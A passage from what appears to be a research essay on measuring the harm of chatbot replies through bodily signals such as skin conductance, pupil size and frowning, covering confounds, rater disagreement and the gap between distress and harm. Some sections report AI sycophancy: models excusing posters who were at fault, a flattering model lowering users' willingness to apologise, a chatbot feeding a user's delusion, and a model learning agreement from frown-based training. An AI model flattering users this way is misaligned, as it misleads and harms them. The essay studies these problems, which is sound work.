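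A response could also shrink because someone is tired. To rule this out, researchers change the stimulus and check that the response recovers. According to *The mechanism of dishabituation*, the original stimulus should also produce a larger response when it returns.

Skin conductance is so closely tied to novelty that *Effects of interstimulus interval and significance on electrodermal and central measures* calls it the "yardstick" of the orienting response in humans. In *Novelty detection and orienting* (Zimmer and Richter, 2022), 144 people rested for six minutes and then heard six softly spoken digits, 16 seconds apart. The average skin conductance response was 2.70 µS for the first digit, 1.41 for the second and 0.63 for the sixth. It rose to 0.99 for the next sound, the number ten played backwards. The researchers varied the order of the digits, so the decline was due to their position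 in the series, not to the digits themselves. Although the digits were harmless, the first produced a response more than four times as large as the sixth.

The recovery was statistically significant but small, since the fourth, fifth and sixth digits had averaged 0.89. Some of the decline may therefore reflect people settling into the experiment instead of learning to expect digits. Either explanation is a problem for an evaluator who shows people a series of chatbot replies.

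In a hypothetical example, a harm score flags any skin conductance response above 0.10 µS. Novelty alone produces a response of 0.20 µS to the first reply of a session, and this part shrinks by a quarter with each further reply. The content of a hurtful reply adds 0.05 µS, while that of a bland one adds nothing.

| Position in the session | Bland reply | Hurtful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.20 µS | 0.25 µS |
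| 3rd | 0.11 µS | 0.16 µS |
| 5th | 0.06 µS | 0.11 µS |
| 10th | 0.02 µS | 0.07 µS |

The hurtful reply counts as harmful if it comes first but harmless if it comes tenth, where it scores about a third as high as a bland reply in first place. Any validation study would need to vary the order between readers so that novelty didn't raise one reply's average score more than another's. A single reader's score would still depend on the reply's position.

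Habituation may distort comparisons between emotional and neutral content less. In *The pupil's response to affective pictures*, Snowden, O'Farrell and colleagues (2016) showed 22 people the same ten frightening and ten neutral pictures in four successive blocks. Pupils were wider for the frightening pictures than for the neutral ones, and the difference was about as large in the last block as in the first. But pupils were larger overall in later blocks, so a fixed cut-off would still have given different results at different times. Among the other signals, Bradley, Keil and Lang report that the heart soon stops slowing when the same picture is repeated, but one EEG response, the late positive potential, stays larger for emotional pictures even after many repetitions.

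A fading response is also hard to interpret. A reader may sweat less at the tenth insult of the day because she has stopped caring, or because insults no longer surprise her although they still hurt. During a harassment campaign, the measured response could therefore weaken even as the harm increases.

Sokolov's theory covers significance as well as novelty. The volunteer reading about her break-up might respond to any reply that mentions her ex, however kind. Zimmer and Richter tried to make some digits significant by telling participants to listen closely to them, but this did not increase the skin conductance response. They point out that their instructions involved little effort or personal relevance, which are known to affect this response considerably.

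Researchers have traditionally left 10 to 60 seconds between stimuli so that one skin conductance response can subside before the next begins. A person can read two or three sentences in 10 seconds, so the responses to them may overlap.

### Mental effort

Thinking hard produces several of the same signals as being upset. *Pupillary and Microsaccadic Responses to Cognitive Effort and Emotional Arousal* describes a classic experiment in which Kahneman and Beatty asked people to remember strings of digits. The longer the string, the wider their pupils became. Ayres and colleagues examined 33 experiments in which each person solved problems of varying difficulty, and found that eye measures were the most sensitive to difficulty, followed by measures of the heart and lungs, the skin and the brain. People's own ratings of difficulty were more valid than any of the physiological measures.

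Hard problems reduce heart rate variability partly by making people breathe faster and raising their blood pressure. Ayres and colleagues also describe a study in which skin conductance level increased step by step as a memory task became harder. Another study found that skin conductance explained only about 22% of the variation in mental load. That is too little to measure load well, but an influence of that size could seriously distort a harm score.

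Bradley and colleagues suggest that effort and emotion may widen the pupil in different ways. Effort seems to relax the muscle that narrows the pupil, while emotional pictures seem to activate the muscle that widens it. A camera can measure only the pupil's diameter, which may be the same in both cases.

The instructions in a test can change the signals. Zimmer and Richter's participants had to decide whether each digit was one of their targets and, if it was, whether the speaker was a woman. Three to four seconds after the first digit, their heart rate was 2.0 beats per minute above baseline. At the same point after the backwards number, which had no part in the task, it was 3.6 below baseline. An earlier experiment by Zimmer, in which people just listened to similar sounds, found only heart rate slowing. If an evaluator asks volunteers to rate each reply for harmfulness while sensors record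 their reactions, the recordings will partly reflect the effort of rating.

Participants in the experiments that Ayres and colleagues reviewed solved problems, so the results do not show how much difficult prose affects the body. But understanding a dense paragraph also requires holding several ideas in mind at once, so it probably affects the pupil or heart. Blinking is an especially poor guide because workload and fatigue tend to make people blink more, while tasks that demand close visual attention, such as reading, make them blink less.

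Mental effort is a difficult confound because good answers often take effort to understand. A harm score that rose with effort would be higher for a chatbot that explains the terms of a borrower's mortgage than for one that tells her not to worry.

### Surprise, humour, sexual interest and moral anger

A reply can be surprising even when its words are familiar. *Habituation of Central and Electrodermal Responses to an Auditory Two-Stimulus Oddball Paradigm* explains that an event triggers an orienting response when it does not match the memory trace left by earlier ones. A mild rebuke is a mismatch if a chatbot has been polite for weeks, and a kind word might be one if it has been playing a sarcastic villain at the user's request. The size of the response would then depend on the chatbot's history with that user, which a score for a single reply does not include.

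Jokes often depend on surprise, and Kreibig's review found that skin conductance rises during amusement. Richter and Slade imagine a car that slows down whenever its driver's body shows signs of distraction. When a passenger tells a joke, the driver's reaction registers as distraction and the car brakes. A content filter that inferred harm from bodily reactions might similarly block the chatbot jokes that users find funniest.

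Sexual interest widens the pupil too. In an early study, Hess and Polt found that men's and women's pupils widened when they looked at half-naked members of the opposite sex. Researchers have since used this response to measure sexual interest in enough studies for a meta-analysis, *Measurement of Sexual Interests with Pupillary Responses* (Attard-Johnson, Vasilev and colleagues, 2021). When a harm researcher attributes a widened pupil to distress, another researcher could therefore attribute it to sexual interest.

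*Emotion and motivation II* (2001) found that threat, mutilation and erotica produced the largest reactions in both sexes. Women reacted more defensively than men to all kinds of unpleasant pictures, while men showed a stronger pleasant reaction than women only to erotica. A sexist meme showing a half-dressed woman could widen a man's pupils because he is attracted to her and a woman's because the meme disgusts her. Averaging the two responses would give the meme a high score and hide the viewers' opposite reactions.

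Anger on someone else's behalf is harder to classify, because the content that causes it may be valuable. A news report that exposes cruelty in a care home may anger readers as much as a post that mocks the residents. The anger is real and unpleasant in both cases, so even a sensor that identified it perfectly could not distinguish the report from the post. The two differ in how they affect the residents, who may never read them.

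### Signals that separate unpleasant from pleasant arousal

Some of these confounds would matter less if a sensor could distinguish unpleasant from pleasant arousal. Zaehringer and colleagues describe skin conductance and pupil size mainly as signals of arousal, and the startle blink, facial muscle activity and heart rate as signals of valence.

The startle blink, a defensive reflex to sudden noise, is usually stronger when people are looking at something unpleasant and weaker when they are looking at something pleasant, so it can distinguish responses to mutilation from responses to erotica where skin conductance can't. But *Emotion and motivation I* found that the size of this effect varied with arousal, so the blink is least informative about content that is unpleasant but not arousing, such as a discouraging remark. Attention may also affect the blink. Bradley, Keil and Lang report that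 people respond more slowly to a sound while looking at an emotional picture, whether pleasant or unpleasant. They measured deliberate responses, not blinks, but their finding suggests that being absorbed in a text could change how readers react to the noise.

The frown muscle tends to contract in response to unpleasant content and relax in response to pleasant content, and measuring it doesn't require playing a noise. Its main weakness as a measure is that it also responds to mental effort. A reader who is concentrating may frown, sweat and have wide pupils, just as an upset reader might.

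Heart rate distinguishes unpleasant from pleasant material less clearly. In the experiment on pupils, it fell on average by 1.8 beats per minute for unpleasant pictures, 0.9 for pleasant ones and 0.8 for neutral ones. The difference of 0.9 beats between unpleasant and pleasant pictures is small next to other influences. The backwards number in Zimmer and Richter's experiment slowed the heart by 2.9 beats per minute over the first four seconds, and erotica was among the pictures that slowed it most in *Emotion and motivation I*. Brouwer and colleagues found higher heart rates during pleasant blocks than unpleasant ones, but they cite some earlier studies in which arousal raised heart rate and others in which it lowered it.

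By a rough calculation, a valence signal such as frowning might raise the share of correct alarms from 7% to 10%. In the example with 60% false alarms, the score flagged 40 harmful replies and 570 harmless ones. The calculation assumes that half of those harmless replies are pleasant and half are merely demanding, and that readers frown at 80% of the harmful and demanding replies but only 20% of the pleasant ones. If the evaluator keeps only the flagged replies that made readers frown, 317 remain, of which 32 are harmful. Most of the remaining false alarms are demanding replies.

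### The polygraph

The polygraph is much older than physiological harm metrics and depends on the same kind of inference. An examiner asks a person questions while the polygraph records signals such as heart rate, then infers from those signals whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on polygraphs for the US government, especially on their use in screening employees for spies.

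The committee found that truthful people can show the reactions expected of liars. Anxiety about the test affects the signals, as does fear of being judged deceptive, which truthful people also feel. There is some evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. The committee concluded that this ambiguity is inherent in the signals, so better technique would improve accuracy only modestly.

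Even so, polygraph results are related to lying. The National Research Council calculated a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 laboratory datasets. This index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The council's committee thought the studies, most of which used mock crimes, almost certainly overestimated accuracy in real investigations. It described the evidence overall as "scanty and scientifically weak".

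To show how such a test would perform in screening, the committee imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve.

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

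The first threshold would leave investigators to find eight spies among 1,606 suspects, while the second would let eight of the ten spies pass. The committee judged the polygraph too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal agency employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department's testing programme shrank from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

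At the first threshold, the polygraph catches 80% of spies and has a false alarm rate of 16%, which is slightly better than the imaginary harm score at the start of this section. Yet 17% of the harm score's alarms were correct, compared with only 0.5% of the polygraph's, because 5% of the replies were harmful and only 0.1% of the people tested were spies. If only 0.1% of a chatbot's replies were harmful, the share of correct alarms would be even lower for the harm score than for the polygraph.

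Measuring harm with physiological signals is in some ways easier than detecting lies with a polygraph. Spies have a strong reason to beat the polygraph, and people can alter all the signals it uses through physical or mental effort. Most volunteers have no reason to disguise their reactions to a chatbot. An evaluator can also reduce random error by showing the same reply to many readers, which a polygraph examiner can't do with a single suspect.

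The evaluator's task is more difficult because most questions about whether an AI reply harmed someone are closer to the vague questions used in polygraph screening than to questions of plain fact. Whether an employee took a file home is a fact, and in a mock crime the experimenter knows the answer. The committee thought the polygraph worked worse in screening partly because the questions are vaguer. An employee may not know whether a careless remark at dinner counts as revealing classified information, and no agency had clear and stable criteria for judging the answers.

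The committee also compared polygraph screening with medicine, where doctors can use an imprecise test on many people if a more accurate one is available for those who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, but an evaluator of chatbot replies can read the flagged replies and ask the volunteers about them. Suppose she correctly identified 90% of harmful replies and wrongly judged 10% of harmless ones to be harmful. If she reviewed every reply without a sensor, 32% of those she judged harmful would be harmful. If she reviewed only the replies flagged by the score with 20% false alarms, and her mistakes were unrelated to the sensor's, that figure would rise to 65%, though she would miss 14 of the 50 harmful replies instead of five. With 60% false alarms, it would rise only to 39%, and she would still miss 14.

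## How disagreement between people affects the measure

Volunteers may give conflicting answers about a flagged reply, and their recordings may conflict too. The reply may contradict one volunteer's opinions and confirm another's. The volunteers may disagree about whether it is harmful. Or they may be equally upset but sweat by very different amounts. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and an average score hides all of them.

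### Reactions to opposed opinions

Political messages are convenient for studying contradiction because researchers can ask people for their opinions beforehand. In *Hot Politics?*, Bakker, Schumacher and Rooduijn (2021) tested 397 Dutch adults at a university laboratory, a media museum, two festivals, a fair and a motorcycle event. Participants watched clips of about a minute on issues such as immigration and climate change, with a left-wing or right-wing voice-over chosen at random.

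The more a clip contradicted a participant's opinion, the more the frown muscle contracted. The effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations of extra frowning for each standard deviation of contradiction, and came mostly from the clips on income inequality and one version of the immigration clips. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but its estimate and standard error imply about 0.02. Clips that people agreed with did not make them smile more. Skin conductance rose slightly more in people with extreme opinions on the issue.

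People may frown at a statement because they disagree with it. This is a problem for a harm metric, because frown muscle activity is one of the few signals that help separate unpleasant from pleasant content. For example, a man who believes that vaccines cause autism may frown when a chatbot politely corrects him, much as he would at an insult. If he does, a chatbot trained to avoid frowns would learn to agree with him.

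Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how the body responds to political opponents. *Putting the affect into affective polarisation* (Bakker and Lelkes, 2024) reports that a few studies found higher skin conductance in response to information from the opposing party, but several found no difference. Two studies, including the Dutch one, found more frowning at opposed messages, and two did not. One of those two had a small sample, and the other used real campaign advertisements that participants may already have seen. Pictures of opposing politicians increased activity in both the frown and smile muscles in one experiment. In another, they produced a stronger response in a lip muscle that researchers link to disgust.

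The experiments did not compare being contradicted with being hurt, so none of these results shows that a signal can distinguish the two. A suitable test would use four versions of a reply: respectful agreement, contemptuous agreement ("You're right, for once"), respectful disagreement, and contemptuous disagreement. If respectful disagreement produced as much frowning as contemptuous agreement, frowning could not serve as a measure of hurt.

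### Political attitudes and reactions to threat

People with different politics might also differ in how strongly they react to anything threatening. If conservatives reacted more strongly than liberals, the same violent image would get a higher harm score from a conservative panel, even if the image had nothing to do with politics.

Oxley and colleagues reported a difference of this kind in *Political Attitudes Vary with Physiological Traits* (2008). They recruited 46 people with strong political beliefs in Lincoln, Nebraska, and asked them about 18 issues, including military spending, immigration and the death penalty. About two months later, the participants looked at 33 images. Three were threatening: a large spider on a frightened person's face, a dazed person with a bloody face, and an open wound with maggots in it.

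Participants who favoured what the researchers called socially protective policies showed a larger rise in skin conductance when they saw the threatening images (p = 0.05). After adjustment for age, gender, income and education, the standardised coefficient was 0.38 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.14 to 0.62). The researchers found no such relation for pictures of a rabbit, a bowl of fruit and a happy child. Participants who favoured these policies also tended to blink harder at sudden noises, but that difference was statistically significant only after the adjustment.

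The result prompted much research on physiology and politics but has not held up well. Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues report in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats* that they could not find the pattern in their own data from Amsterdam and Philadelphia. They then obtained the original images from Oxley's team, registered their methods in advance and tested 202 people in Philadelphia. Skin conductance responses to the threatening images were again unrelated to conservatism.

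Arceneaux, Bakker and Schumacher (2026), in *Being of one mind*, count four independent studies, including their own, that failed to replicate the link between conservatism and physiological sensitivity to threat. They also report new null results from 172 people in the Netherlands and 71 in the United States. *Physiological threat sensitivity predicts anti-immigrant attitudes* does report a link, but with a narrower set of opinions. An evaluator probably doesn't need to correct harm scores for a general conservative sensitivity to threat, but she still needs to know what her readers think about the subject of each reply.

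### How safety ratings vary between people

Readers may also disagree about whether a piece of content is harmful. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images along with the prompts that produced them. The raters came from 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and 20 to 30 of the groups rated each image. Agreement between raters was low, at 0.24, though probably lower than it would be for ordinary images, because the researchers favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

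Group differences were real but modest. The probability that a woman would find an image more harmful to herself than a man would find it to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black raters compared with White raters, it was 0.57. When people rated how harmful others would find the images, these probabilities fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

Even modest differences between raters can change which images an evaluator flags. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, then compared the two average scores. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups were each likely to flag 24 to 28 that other raters would pass. Groups may also differ in how sharply their ratings rise as content becomes more severe, and *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes ways to measure this.

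Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. One gave a higher score than another in 52% of comparisons and a lower score in only 15%. The stricter expert also gave 92% of the responses the same low score for how well they maintained boundaries, while the more lenient one used the upper part of the scale. Random error would not produce such a lopsided pattern, so more ratings from the same experts would not make them agree.

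### Why a bodily signal cannot settle the disagreement

A reader's bodily reaction depends on how she interprets the content, which is often what readers disagree about. Physiological recordings are therefore not a neutral way to resolve conflicting ratings.

*SimBench* (2025) includes an example from DICES, a collection of 990 chatbot conversations that raters in the United States and India judged for safety. After a person says they are fine, the chatbot replies, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One reader might find this considerate and another might find it sulky. If only the second reader's skin conductance rises, the recording may confirm that she took the remark badly, but it doesn't show that she understood it correctly, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

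A reader who recognises a coded insult may react strongly, while one who has never seen the code feels nothing. The average of their responses would depend on how many people in the panel knew the code. The evaluator would do better to ask each reader what they thought the phrase meant.

Because people can take offence calmly, two viewers with identical physiological recordings may disagree about whether an image is demeaning, and the recordings would not show that either of them is wrong.

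Replacing ratings with sensors could also shift influence from one group to another. Women in the study by Rastogi and colleagues rated images as somewhat more harmful than men did. In the Dutch experiment with political clips, women's skin conductance rose less than men's in an exploratory analysis. The studies used different material, so the contrast may not hold for any one set of content. If it did, switching a panel from ratings to skin conductance would shift weight from women's objections to men's.

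### Reactions that people do not report

Physiological recordings could still reveal reactions that people hide or do not notice. Bakker and Lelkes describe "partisan ostriches", who have a bodily response to politics but report little feeling, and "political parrots", who report strong feelings without a matching bodily response. A reader who wants to seem unbothered by a sexist joke might also have a bodily response but report little feeling, and a survey alone would miss her reaction.

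The Dutch experiment provides some evidence for this view. Reported anger correlated at only 0.02 with skin conductance and 0.08 with frowning. Among 134 people who watched an immigration clip and reported their emotions, more frowning predicted a larger change of opinion, even after the researchers accounted for reported anger, anxiety and enthusiasm. Skin conductance showed a similar but weaker relation. The signals may have contained information that the reports did not. However, changing one's mind is not a harm, and about three-quarters of positions in the whole experiment moved by less than one point on a nine-point scale.

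A mismatch between reported and physiological arousal is also weak evidence of a hidden feeling. If the two correlate at 0.10, and an evaluator divides people at the average of each, about 47% will be high on one and low on the other. This would happen even if nobody hid anything and the measures were just noisy. Arceneaux and colleagues, who proposed the four combinations of high and low responses, predicted that people high on both would be the most socially conservative. Their Dutch data did not support the prediction, and their American data, from only 71 people, partly supported it. They also cite researchers who argue that high reported arousal cannot occur without a bodily response, so such cases would have to be measurement errors.

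The opposite error, dismissing reported distress because sensors detect no arousal, matters just as much when assessing harm. *Reflecting on Existential Threats Elicits Self-Reported Negative Affect but No Physiological Arousal* describes people who reported feeling worse without the expected bodily change. When the measures disagree, a more cautious evaluator would ask the reader further questions without assuming that either measure is right.

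### Individual response patterns

People who are equally upset can show it in different physiological signals. Psychophysiologists use the term individual response stereotypy for a person's tendency to react most strongly in the same signal across different situations. One reader's palms may sweat whenever she is stressed, while another's stay dry but her heart speeds up. A score based on skin conductance alone would detect distress only in the first reader.

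Combining several signals helps only if the evaluator knows how to combine them for each person. Cuve and colleagues found that changes in heart rate only weakly predicted changes in pupil size and skin conductance, and that skin conductance did not reliably predict pupil size. Pupil size followed reported arousal more closely during pleasant states, while skin conductance followed it more closely during unpleasant ones. But some people's pupils followed their feelings more closely in unpleasant states.

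A physiological score could be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. Laulan, Millet and Rimmele (2026), in *Emotional Coherence Under Hypoxia and Aging*, cite film studies in which older adults reported at least as much arousal as younger ones, but their bodies responded less. A skin conductance score might therefore underestimate how much a reply upset older readers. Sadness may be an exception, since one study found a closer match between feelings and physiology in older adults. Laulan and colleagues also note that suppressing an emotion weakens this match, so a score may be least accurate for people who habitually hide what they feel.

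An evaluator might try to calibrate the score by first showing each reader some standard unpleasant pictures. Bakker, Schumacher and Rooduijn recommend such pictures as a benchmark for judging the size of political effects, but calibrating individuals this way works only if people who react strongly to one threat also react strongly to others. Arceneaux and colleagues report that the 2020 replication of Oxley's experiment found no sign of a common trait behind people's responses to the different images. A reader's response to a picture of a spider may therefore not predict well how strongly she would respond to an insult.

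### Correlation within and between people

A signal can follow distress when researchers compare moments within one person but not when they compare different people, or the reverse. In the hypothetical table below, three readers each see three replies. Each cell gives reported distress on a scale from 0 to 10, followed by skin conductance.

| Reader | Mild reply | Harsh reply | Cruel reply |
|---|---|---|---|
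| Ana | 2; 8.0 µS | 3; 8.1 µS | 4; 8.2 µS |
| Beth | 4; 5.0 µS | 5; 5.1 µS | 6; 5.2 µS |
| Carla | 6; 2.0 µS | 7; 2.1 µS | 8; 2.2 µS |

Within each reader, conductance rises linearly with distress, so the correlation is +1. Across readers, average conductance falls linearly as average distress rises, so the correlation is −1. Carla, for example, is the most upset on average and has the lowest average conductance. Pooling all nine pairs of numbers gives a correlation of −0.88, from which a researcher might conclude that higher conductance indicates less distress.

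An evaluator needs the within-person correlation to monitor one user over time and the between-person correlation to judge which of several readers a reply upset most. To compare replies, an evaluator should show all of them to the same readers. If only Ana read the mild reply and only Carla read the cruel one, the mild reply would score 8.0 µS and the cruel one 2.2 µS.

Subtracting each reader's baseline would solve the problem in this example, because the readers differ only in their starting levels. It would not be enough if Ana's conductance rose ten times as much as Carla's for the same increase in distress.

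Measured within-person correlations are far below 1. In *The ‘Threat of Scream’ paradigm*, an experiment on anxiety, the within-person correlation between skin conductance level and reported anxiety averaged 0.21 across 26 people. Laulan and colleagues describe earlier within-person correlations for heart rate and skin conductance as small to moderate.

Averaging across people can make the link between reported arousal and physiological response look much closer than it is for individuals. In *Intraindividual Variability Matters*, Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which people rated emotional material while sensors recorded their skin conductance and startle blinks. They sorted each person's trials by how arousing that person had found them. For one sample of 483 people who looked at pictures, they summarised the skin conductance responses in two ways.

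When the data were averaged across people first, trials with similar arousal ratings produced similar skin conductance responses, and the match with a model that assumed this relationship was 0.55. When each person's pattern of responses was worked out first and the patterns were then averaged, the results no longer supported that model. They fitted better with the idea that similar feelings can come with different bodily responses. The two summaries correlated at only 0.08, and the one based on personal patterns represented individual participants better.

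An average curve that rises smoothly with arousal can help researchers compare sets of content, but it is not enough to infer how one reader felt from her response to one reply.

### Combining the responses of several viewers

Even when responses are perfectly calibrated, an evaluator must decide how to combine them. Suppose ten people view a meme, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how strongly each reacts. Two viewers score 0.9 and the other eight score 0.1. All ten viewers of a second meme score 0.26.

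| Summary | First meme | Second meme |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Share of viewers above 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Mean of the two strongest responders | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Mean of the other eight | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two memes have the same mean response, although the first may have badly upset two people and the second may have mildly annoyed everyone. If the two strong responders are the only women on the panel and the first meme demeans women, the mean hides the reaction that matters most. Adding more men would lower the mean without changing the meme's effect on either woman.

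The maximum would reveal strong reactions, but it is very sensitive to error. Suppose each viewer has a 5% chance of reaching 0.9 for an irrelevant reason, such as a cough. With ten viewers, the maximum would reach 0.9 for about 40% of harmless memes, and with 50 viewers for about 92%. Requiring two strong responses would reduce the false alarm rate with ten viewers to about 9%, but it would also miss a meme that deeply upset only one person.

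Scores for separate groups are useful when the evaluator has a reason to expect a difference, for example because the content is aimed at a particular group. But they require many more people. With 20 viewers from each of the 30 groups that Rastogi and colleagues used, every meme would need 600 viewers. Testing all 30 groups separately, with a 5% false alarm rate for each, would also produce at least one false alarm for about 79% of harmless memes if the errors were independent. Choosing the relevant groups before looking at the responses would avoid much of this problem.

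Demographic groups may also fail to capture what the strong responders have in common. If the content is a chatbot's relationship advice, they might be the two people who have recently been through a break-up. If one is a man and the other a woman, and there are five people of each gender, both groups would have a mean of 0.26 and a comparison by gender would show no difference.

Keeping the whole distribution of responses preserves this information. Organisers of the EXIST competition in sexism detection already do something similar with ratings. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz et al., 2025) describes a "soft" evaluation that compares a system's predicted probabilities with the proportion of annotators who chose each label. The conventional "hard" evaluation uses one label per item and drops items without a sufficient majority, which removes some of the most disputed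 content. Researchers measuring bodily responses could similarly publish all ten viewers' scores and try to find out why two of them reacted so strongly.

When people react differently to the same content, a content filter or training signal still needs a single decision. Someone has to choose how much two strong reactions count against eight mild ones, or how much each group counts. The Contextual Stress Framework, a proposed harm score, uses audience weights for the second choice. More accurate sensors would not determine either choice.

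## Whether momentary distress amounts to harm

Even if a sensor could measure distress perfectly, an evaluator would still have to decide whether the distress amounted to harm, meaning a setback to someone's health, interests or standing. An evaluator who treated distress as harm would overcount harm if upsetting replies often left people no worse off, and would miss any harm from replies that people enjoyed.

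### Distress without harm

A woman describes a breast lump to a chatbot, and it tells her to see a doctor this week because the lump could be cancer. She is frightened and sleeps badly. Her distress counts against the reply, but whether the reply harmed her overall depends on what she would have done without it. A soothing answer would have let her sleep, but she might then have put off the appointment for six months. A recording of her reaction to the actual reply contains no information about what would have happened after the soothing one.

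Some text-based systems try to weigh such consequences. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list everyone a reply might affect, along with the likely harms and benefits to each. The list separates transient emotional changes from persistent ones, and it includes harms to property, liberty and social life that a person need not feel at the time. In one example, a user asks what instigated the Rwandan genocide. The system predicts a low chance of emotional harm to the user and a high chance that the user gains accurate information, but these predictions were not based on observing users. After Li and colleagues fitted the system to prompts labelled as harmful or benign, a benefit counted only about 7.6% as much as a harm, while a physiological distress score does not count benefits at all.

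People sometimes seek out distress. Someone who asks a chatbot for a tragic story and cries at the ending has got what she wanted. In exposure therapy, a therapist helps a patient who fears dogs to approach them in stages, and the fear usually subsides over repeated sessions. If distress were scored as harm, the first session would count as the most harmful and an afternoon at home as harmless, although avoiding dogs tends to keep the fear going.

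Distress is better evidence of harm when the evaluator compares two equally useful replies. If two replies to a woman who has found a lump are equally likely to get her to a doctor, the one that frightens her less is better. A cruel remark with no useful information has no benefit to offset the distress it causes.

### Harm without distress

Suppose two women with breast lumps receive the same reassuring reply from an AI system. Both relax and put off seeing a doctor, but one has a harmless cyst and the other has cancer. Their physiological recordings could be identical, yet only the woman with cancer has suffered a setback. A better sensor could not reveal this difference, because it depends on the lump rather than on how the women reacted. The same is true of persuasive falsehoods in general, because a reader who can't tell a welcome falsehood from a welcome truth has no reason to react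 to them differently.

Flattery is the best-studied case in chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every poster to be at fault, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

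In one of their experiments, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers set the model either to endorse the user's actions or not to. On seven-point scales, the people who talked to the flattering model were afterwards 1.04 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

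Cheng and colleagues report no measure of distress, but the flattering model would probably have scored better on one because people liked it more. The experiment is also evidence about honest criticism, since participants whose model did not simply endorse them thought less of it but were more willing to make amends afterwards.

It is less clear how much harm the flattery did. Participants reported only what they intended to do. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Everyone talked to one of the two models, so the experiment can't separate how much flattery raised people's conviction from how much the other model lowered it.

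Flattery may be more dangerous when it strengthens a delusion. A man whose chatbot assures him that he has overturned modern physics may be elated, so even a perfect distress sensor would record nothing. Skin conductance might show his excitement but not his delusion.

### Dependence on chatbots

Someone who grows dependent on a chatbot may enjoy every conversation, so researchers have to look at how the person's life changes over weeks or months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires before and after the trial measured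 loneliness (on an eight-item scale), socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, emphasised that participants were less lonely on average afterwards but that longer daily use was associated with worse outcomes. The October 2025 version reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effects, and that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

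The absence of an effect is informative because the trial was fairly large. With about 327 people for each type of interface, a comparison of two types would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, and adjusting for people's initial scores would have made it more sensitive. But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one, or why loneliness fell on average. Participants also averaged only about five minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

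The link between heavier use and worse outcomes is harder to interpret because Fang and colleagues did not assign people to use the chatbot for longer. Lonely people may use chatbots more. The analysis partly addressed this by adjusting for how lonely participants were at the start, but it could not adjust for what happened during the month. For example, a participant who lost her job in the second week might have become lonelier and also used the chatbot more.

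Other studies have similarly mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and the chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. It did not predict changes on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected on that measure went on to use chatbots more.

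A chatbot could also leave people worse off by taking the place of something better. 404 Media reports on an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen person had a significant effect on new college students' loneliness and chatting with a chatbot did not. A student who spent her evenings with the chatbot might never feel bad during a conversation but still miss the chance to make a friend.

Averages may hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI says emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group of users, whose outcomes may not be noticeable in overall trends. If a chatbot made 2% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations, about a tenth of what the comparison above could reliably detect.

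### The Contextual Stress Framework

One way to deal with harmless distress is to count stress only when it comes with a sense that someone has broken a norm. In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) base a measure of toxicity, the Contextual Stress Framework, on this idea. They argue that a text is not toxic in itself. An insult in Chinese does no harm to a recipient who can't read Chinese, and a joke its author thinks flattering may distress the person who hears it.

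The unit of measurement is therefore an event, *e*, made up of a message, its context and one member of the audience (a person or a group). Each event has two scores between 0 and 1:

- ν (nu) is the degree to which that audience member perceives the message as violating relevant norms.
- σ (sigma) is the degree of stress in that audience member that is attributable to the message as they interpret it.

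A function *g* combines the two into the event's toxicity:

τ(*e*) = *g*(ν, σ)

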